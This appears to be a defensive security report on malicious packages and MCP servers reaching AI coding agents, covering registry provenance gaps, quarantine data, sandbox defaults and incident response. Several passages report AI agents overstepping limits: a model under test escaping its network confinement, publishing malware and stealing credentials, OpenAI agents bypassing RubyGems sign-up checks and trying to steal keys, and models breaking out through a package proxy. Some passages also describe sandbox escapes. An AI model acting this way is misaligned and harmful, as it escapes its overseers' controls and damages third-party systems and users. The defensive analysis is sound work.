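Suppose a maintainer registered `oldname/tool` as a package's trusted repository, later renamed the GitHub account and never updated the entry on npm. An outsider could claim `oldname`, create a repository called `tool` and add a workflow with the expected file name. GitHub would issue a genuine identity token for `oldname/tool`. Because npm compared only the name, it would accept the upload. The attestation would also be valid and would name the same repository as the previous release.

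GitHub has also changed its identity tokens. According to BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats*, the main identity field now includes permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, by default for new repositories. A later owner of the same name gets different numbers. A registry benefits only if it compares these numbers, and users who verify attestations should compare them too.

The affected packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, or about 6,700 each on average, so many of them were probably little used. Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing one of these packages, so agents do request them, but a package that an attacker could take over isn't necessarily malicious. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Even little-used packages may therefore reach some of those machines.

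### Worm releases with valid provenance

*The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes a worm (malware that spreads itself) that used access gained from one victim to publish infected versions of other packages. It published many of its npm releases through trusted publishing. Because it used the projects' own release pipelines, it didn't need an npm password, and the releases' attestations were genuine.

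Proulx (2026) explains how attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's packages. npm checked the repository and the name of the workflow file but accepted that file from any branch, so the attackers ran it from a throwaway branch. They changed nothing on the main branch, so Red Hat's rules protecting that branch did not stop them. The attestation correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked that record.

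Maintainers can close this gap by filling in an optional field in the trusted publishing entry, which many leave blank. The field names a GitHub environment, a set of conditions that a workflow must meet before it can continue. The maintainer can allow only protected branches to use the environment and require a person to approve each release. PyPI recommends the same kind of review. The change takes about five minutes per package and would have stopped the worm's releases from throwaway branches, but not its others.

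Users can't see whether a maintainer has done this, so they have to check each release. A program that adds packages to an internal registry can require that the attestation name the same repository as before and that the release come from the project's usual branch or version tag. Tools that check only the signature will accept a release like Red Hat's. An agent should not treat a provenance badge as approval.

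### Quarantine and removal

PyPI can quarantine a project reported as malware, which blocks installs while an administrator investigates. The administrator can lift the quarantine if the report was wrong. Reports from trusted researchers count for more, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically.

PyPI gives detailed times for two quarantines, and the automatic one was slower. PyPI quarantined litellm 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report, while the automatic quarantine of telnyx took 1 hour 57 minutes. Two cases are too few to establish the usual speed, but they show that an automatic system may still have to wait for enough people to report the package.

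PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It resolved about 92% within a day. The rest, roughly 160 reports, took up to four days. These times are measured from when somebody files a report, so they leave out the time before anyone notices the malware, which for litellm was more than half of the total. Socket says malware used to stay on PyPI for months, but that since August 2023 administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours. The 2025 rate is about the same, so most of the improvement came before 2025.

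The number of new projects on PyPI rose from an average of about 360 a day in 2025 to 700–800 a day by April 2026. On npm, people publish more than 30,000 packages every day, according to GitHub.

The number of removals depends heavily on what attackers are trying at the time. PyPI removed 65 projects in 2019, about 500 in 2020, about 27,000 in 2021 and about 12,000 in 2022, according to its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). Most of the 2021 removals were for dependency confusion, which Birsan had made widely known that February.

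Security companies' totals are even harder to interpret. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* counts 1.8 million malicious packages, and attributes 96.6% of those from the second quarter of 2026 to npm. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* reports about 166,000 threats in the company's database in May 2026, less than a tenth as many. The two companies evidently count different things. Sonatype's total includes large campaigns that abuse a registry by filling it with packages, many of which few people would ever install. An organisation can't use either number to estimate how likely its agents are to install malware.

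### Copies that removal does not reach

Removing a package from a registry stops new downloads there but does not delete copies already on users' computers, in package managers' caches or in a company's internal registry. An agent could install a copy from the internal registry weeks after PyPI removed the original.

PyPI now includes each project's status in the data that installers and mirrors read. The status can be active, archived (no longer maintained) or quarantined. An internal registry can check the status of every package it holds, say once an hour, and stop serving any that PyPI has quarantined. It should also treat a project's disappearance from PyPI as a warning, because a deleted project may no longer have a status.

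Deleting the local copy may not end the attack either. OSV's *Malicious code in polymarket-mcp-v2 (npm)* (2026) describes a package named like an MCP server. Its install script stole cryptocurrency keys and other credentials, then gave the attacker a way to log in remotely that remains after the user uninstalls the package. OSV therefore advises treating every computer that installed it as compromised. npm 12 would have blocked the script by default.

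### Agents that publish packages

Agents can now pass the sign-up checks that registries designed for people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found setup instructions that named a nonexistent PyPI package, so it published a malicious package under that name.

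The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems in that time. One was a security company's malware scanner, from which the model stole credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. Fifteen systems in an hour is a lot for a new package with no genuine users, and it suggests that automated scanners can be victims too if they run packages where real credentials are within reach.

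PyPI requires an email address, which slowed the model but did not stop it. After failing to get a phone number for an email account, the model found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. It is unclear whether PyPI's check for disposable addresses would now reject that provider. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was in a simulation. Anthropic says that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

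The RubyGems uploads of May 2026 involved many more packages. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attribute the uploads to OpenAI agents partly because hundreds of the package names contain "oai". Anyone can choose such a name, so this alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI confirmed the incident. In a statement in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, apparently as part of a training run.

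Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also ran code on RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal users' API keys through a previously unknown flaw in RubyGems. The researchers don't know whether the attempt succeeded. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can use an attack to carry out a harmless task. The researchers could see only the public packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they cannot say why the agents chose this method.

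The agents got around RubyGems' email confirmation to create accounts in bulk and submitted most of their packages on 11 and 12 May. In response, RubyGems closed registration to everyone for four days. After registration reopened, the agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

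## Limiting what a component can do and responding when one is malicious

No check before installation is perfect, so an organisation should assume that its agents will sometimes load a malicious component. The damage depends on what the component can read, where it can send data and how long it keeps running.

### Switching off install scripts

Two large attacks in 2026 relied on install scripts. In the Axios attack, the new dependency's script installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer (*npm's defaults are bad*, 2026). Robert reports that on 17 June attackers used the same method in more than 286 malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. npm 12, released the next month, would have blocked the scripts in both attacks unless somebody had approved them.

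npm 12 also closes a less obvious route. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a dependency from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program itself. Its code could then run even if the user had switched install scripts off.

A few packages still need scripts, mostly to compile code for the user's computer. npm records approved scripts in the project's `package.json` file, and by default each approval covers only one version, so a malicious update would need a new approval. However, `npm install-scripts approve --all` approves every pending script at once, and an agent may run it to get past a failed build. A person should therefore review any change to the list of approved scripts.

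Disabling install scripts does not stop code that runs later, as the stealer in `agent-framework` did. It also gives little protection when npx starts an MCP server. npm 12 skips the package's install script, but npx then runs the package's main program, which can contain the same malicious code.

### A fresh environment for each task

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine created for one task and deleted afterwards. A virtual machine gives stronger isolation because it has its own operating system kernel, whereas a container shares the host's.

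Disposable environments are effective at ending an attacker's continued access. According to OSV, the npm package `polymarket-mcp-v2` added the attacker's login key to the victim's machine and opened port 22, which is used for remote logins. In a disposable container, both changes would have disappeared when the task ended.

Deleting the environment does not undo a theft, which may take only seconds. Malicious code can also survive the deletion by changing a script or an instruction file in the project. If the agent saves that change to the shared repository, the next environment will load it. The agent's changes should therefore leave the environment only as a pull request that somebody reviews.

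### Keeping long-lived credentials out of reach

The safest environment contains no credential useful to a thief. One way to do this is to give each task its own token, which expires within an hour and works for only one repository.

Another way to protect a key is to give the agent a placeholder instead. When the agent sends a request to a permitted service, a proxy outside its environment replaces the placeholder with the real key. Anthropic calls this masking and offers it in Claude Code. If the litellm stealer had run in such an environment, it would have sent the attackers the placeholder instead of the key.

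Malicious code can still use the key while it runs, because the proxy attaches the key to the code's requests too. A masked GitHub token that can delete repositories is therefore still dangerous. The token should have only the permissions the task needs.

The cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The secrets are available during an earlier setup phase, which also has network access to install packages. A malicious package that runs code on installation could steal them then, so a team should avoid giving secrets to a setup phase that installs new packages.

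Build pipelines need the same care. Aikido reports that the second malicious version of `agent-framework` tried to obtain the signed identity tokens that GitHub issues to workflows. Trusted publishing relies on these tokens, so only the workflow that publishes releases should be able to request tokens accepted for publishing.

### Restricting outbound traffic

A network limit blocks all connections except those to named hosts. It would have stopped the litellm stealer from reaching the attackers' server and the fake prerequisites on ClawHub from downloading their malware.

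The list of allowed hosts has to be short. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can give malicious code a way to send data out, because anyone can open an account there to receive it. The npm registry poses a similar problem because it accepts uploads at the same address as downloads, so malware carrying the attacker's upload token could publish stolen files as a package. Claude Code's proxy normally filters connections by the host name the program supplies, without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

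If the agent gets all its packages from an internal server, it needs no access to public registries. An attacker will then try to get out through that server. In July 2026, AI models under test exploited the package proxy in their test environment to reach the internet, as JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms. An organisation therefore needs to maintain its proxy as carefully as a firewall. By 11 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed three flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's package server, as exploited in real attacks, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

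### Separate permissions for each tool

Running each MCP server in its own container, with access to only the key, folders and hosts it needs, is safer than running it under the user's account.

Suppose the currency converter's hostile description leads the model to send the converter a configuration file. If the converter's server runs locally and can reach only an exchange-rate service, it has no direct way to pass the file to the converter's author. If the author hosts the server, the author receives the file as soon as the model makes the call.

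Restricting a tool's permissions does not stop an attack that uses only the access the tool needs for its job. A malicious email tool such as `postmark-mcp` can blind-copy messages to an attacker with only permission to send email. An organisation can catch these copies by routing all the agent's email through its own mail gateway, which compares the actual recipients with those the agent requested. Other tools need their own checks, such as a limit on whom a payment tool can pay.

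The organisation should decide which tool calls need approval. Codex always asks for approval before a call that the tool's own description marks as destructive, but a malicious server can leave out that mark.

### What the main coding agents do by default

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program. Coding agents differ considerably in how much their default sandboxes cover.

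| Agent | Limit on commands | Network access for commands | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None, because the sandbox is off | No sandbox limit | MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox even when it is on |
| Codex on a user's machine | Can write only in the project and temporary folders | None | Approval of destructive tool calls depends partly on the tool's own label |
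| Cursor | Can write only in the project and temporary folders | A built-in list of hosts | Commands can read the user's login keys |
| Copilot cloud agent | Runs in GitHub's build environment | A list that includes public registries | The firewall does not cover MCP servers or setup steps |

These are the defaults in the companies' documentation as of autumn 2026, and administrators can change most of them. The default setting in Cursor's *Terminal* permits access to a long list of hosts, including GitHub and several cloud storage services where an attacker could open an account, although Cursor describes its network access as blocked by default. When the firewall blocks a request from Copilot, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it.

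Claude Code runs MCP servers with the user's full access even when its sandbox is on. This gap matters most here because `postmark-mcp` and `polymarket-mcp-v2` were both MCP server packages. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* therefore recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime when nobody is watching. The runtime can also wrap a single MCP server, but it is still in beta.

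Some agents can also leave their sandbox or loosen its limits. If a command fails, Claude Code may retry it without sandbox restrictions. Depending on the mode, the retry needs approval from a person, a classifier or an existing rule, but it needs none in the mode that skips permission prompts. According to GitHub (2026), when a command needs the network, Copilot in Visual Studio Code automatically retries it with broader network permissions but keeps the limits on files.

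Four settings close most of these gaps for Claude Code's shell commands:

- `enabled` turns the sandbox on.
- `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. Otherwise it runs commands without one.
- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false, stops the unrestricted retry.
- `strictAllowlist` refuses unlisted hosts without asking the user.

Administrators should set sandbox settings centrally. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives an example of managed settings that permit only Codex's two sandboxed modes. Credentials need separate rules because Claude Code's sandbox, by default, lets commands read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys.

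A team can check its settings by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory and contact an unlisted host. Both attempts should fail. The team should repeat the test with a harmless MCP server that tries the same two things.

### How researchers got around the sandboxes

In July 2026 the security company Pillar reported ways out of the sandboxes in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents wrote a file inside the project that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, so they did not have to break the sandbox itself (The Next Web, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*). Vendors fixed some of the flaws, while Google gave its two flaws a lower severity rating.

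The vendors now protect many of the files that could be used this way. Codex keeps a project's Git data and its own settings folders read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to settings, skills and hooks, so it would have stopped the setup script in MalSkillBench that added a hook. Cursor protects its settings files, but its *sandbox.json reference* lists the folders for rules, skills and agents as writable. A malicious package could therefore leave instructions there for a later session.

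It is not always clear which security gaps count as flaws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* that the security company NCC Group examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex partly to separate vulnerabilities from behaviour the vendors intend. Running an MCP server outside the sandbox is intended behaviour, so a team that waits for a security patch will remain exposed.

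### Enforcement outside the agent's own process

A hostile skill can persuade a model to ignore an instruction or request more access. A limit is more reliable if a separate program enforces it and the model cannot change that program's settings. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system that can run Claude Code, Codex and other agents, works this way:

1. The organisation writes a policy that lists the folders, hosts and credentials a task may use. OpenShell fixes the file limits when it creates the sandbox, although an administrator can change the network rules later.
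2. The whole agent runs inside the sandbox. All its network traffic goes to a supervisor, a separate program outside the agent's environment.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the program that made the request. The policy can let a package manager reach a registry and refuse the same connection from other programs, NVIDIA explains.
4. For web and MCP traffic, the supervisor can allow reading but block writing. This would let an agent download from npm without being able to upload stolen files there.
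5. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor replaces any placeholder with the real credential and sends the request on.
6. If not, it refuses the connection and logs the destination, the program and the reason, according to NVIDIA.

Claude Code's sandbox also uses the operating system and an outside proxy, but Claude Code and its MCP servers run outside the sandbox. OpenShell puts the agent and every process it starts behind the same boundary. NVIDIA also provides a policy prover, which uses formal logic to look for actions that a policy permits but the organisation meant to forbid.

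The check in step 3 is probably weaker for Python packages. pip runs inside the Python interpreter, so a rule that allows the interpreter may also allow malicious Python code. No public test like Pillar's seems to exist for OpenShell. An error in the policy or the supervisor could still let an attack through.

Vuksan points out that a policy can permit an agent to install a package without verifying that it is genuine. His company sells file inspection for NVIDIA's platform, so he has a commercial interest in this point, but he is right. For example, a supervisor that allows an email tool to contact Postmark will also let the blind copies through.

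### Keeping an inventory

When an organisation learns that a package is malicious, it has to find out which of its machines loaded it. Many organisations keep a software bill of materials, a list of every package and version in a program. An AI bill of materials adds components such as models, adapters and datasets.

These lists usually come from a program's lockfile or finished build, so they miss what an agent loads while it works, including packages installed for quick jobs, npx downloads (which sit in a separate cache) and the dependencies of skills. They also miss changes to remotely hosted MCP servers.

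Plugins add another gap. According to Xebia's *Where GitHub Copilot extension points break governance*, GitHub's Copilot command-line program can install them from any GitHub repository that contains a suitable index file, with no review, signing or central list. An organisation may not know that an employee has installed one.

Disposable environments delete the evidence of what an agent installed, so the program around the agent should write a record to a separate server each time it loads a component. The record should include the component's full identifier, version and hash, the time, machine and task, and the credentials the component could access. For packages, the internal registry's download log provides much of this automatically, as long as the network blocks every other source.

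With such a log, a team could have searched for every task that installed `agent-framework` between 20:35 and 21:20 UTC on 17 November. Without one, the team would have had to examine each computer, and the relevant containers might already have been gone.

### What to do when a component is malicious

The order of these steps matters. For example, if a team replaces a password on a machine that still runs the malware, the attacker may steal the new one too.

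1. **Find every place the component was loaded.** Search the load records, lockfiles, package caches, container images, skill folders and MCP settings. Include packages that depend on the bad one, and copies in the internal registry.
2. **Isolate those places.** Disconnect the machines, stop the agents and block the component on the internal registry. Keep the machines switched on if possible, because some evidence exists only in memory.
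3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy network records, agent sessions and the component itself to a separate system. Codex does not export detailed logs unless somebody turns that on, so a team should do so before an incident.
4. **Revoke credentials.** Work from a clean machine and replace every key the component could have read, even if nothing proves that it was stolen. Start with keys that can publish software or create other keys, and look for new accounts that the attacker may have made with them.
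5. **Remove persistence.** Look for new login keys, open ports, startup files and scheduled jobs. Compare the agent's rules, skills, hooks, MCP settings and saved memory with copies from before the infection. Check the shared repositories as well, since rebuilding a laptop won't remove a hostile instruction that the agent has already committed.
6. **Rebuild.** Start from a clean image and a lockfile from before the incident, instead of just deleting the package.
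7. **Report.** Tell the registry, the component's maintainers and anyone whose data may have leaked. Some laws set deadlines. In the EU, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data.

### One infection, hour by hour

Suppose a developer asks an agent to schedule meetings. The agent finds a calendar tool on npm and starts it as an MCP server with npx. The package works, but it contains two copies of a credential stealer. One is in an install script, and the other is in the main program and runs when the agent first uses the calendar.

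The middle column describes a long-lived cloud machine with an older version of npm and none of the limits, and the right-hand column describes an organisation that uses all of them. The times are invented, but the theft and the added login key are based on the `polymarket-mcp-v2` case.

| Time | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The install script uploads keys for GitHub and the company's cloud account. It also adds the attacker's login key. | npm 12 skips the install script. The server starts in its own container. |
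| 09:05 | The agent arranges the first meeting, and nothing looks wrong. | The agent uses the calendar for the first time and the stealer runs. It finds only a placeholder, and the supervisor blocks and logs its connection to the attacker. |
| 10:00 | The attacker copies private repositories and adds a line to a shared AGENTS.md file that tells agents to install the tool. | An analyst sees the alert, finds two other tasks in the load records and isolates all three containers. |
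| 11:00 | Four colleagues' agents read the new instruction and install the tool. | The team saves the logs and revokes the calendar key. |
| 12:00 | The attacker logs in to the first machine and searches the company's cloud storage. | The team finds no changes to shared instructions, deletes the containers and reports the package to npm. |
| 09:00 the next day | The team reads a public warning about the package and starts searching five machines, with no record of which agents loaded it. | The developer uses an approved calendar tool. |

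A newer npm would have changed little in the middle column if the organisation had no other limits, because the main program would have stolen the same keys at 09:05.

Even the protected team has to check the calendar's own records for invitations to people it doesn't know. The server had permission to change the calendar, so between 09:05 and 10:00 the malicious code could have created an event, put the details of private meetings in its description and invited the attacker. The calendar service would have sent that invitation itself, and the supervisor would have seen only a permitted request.
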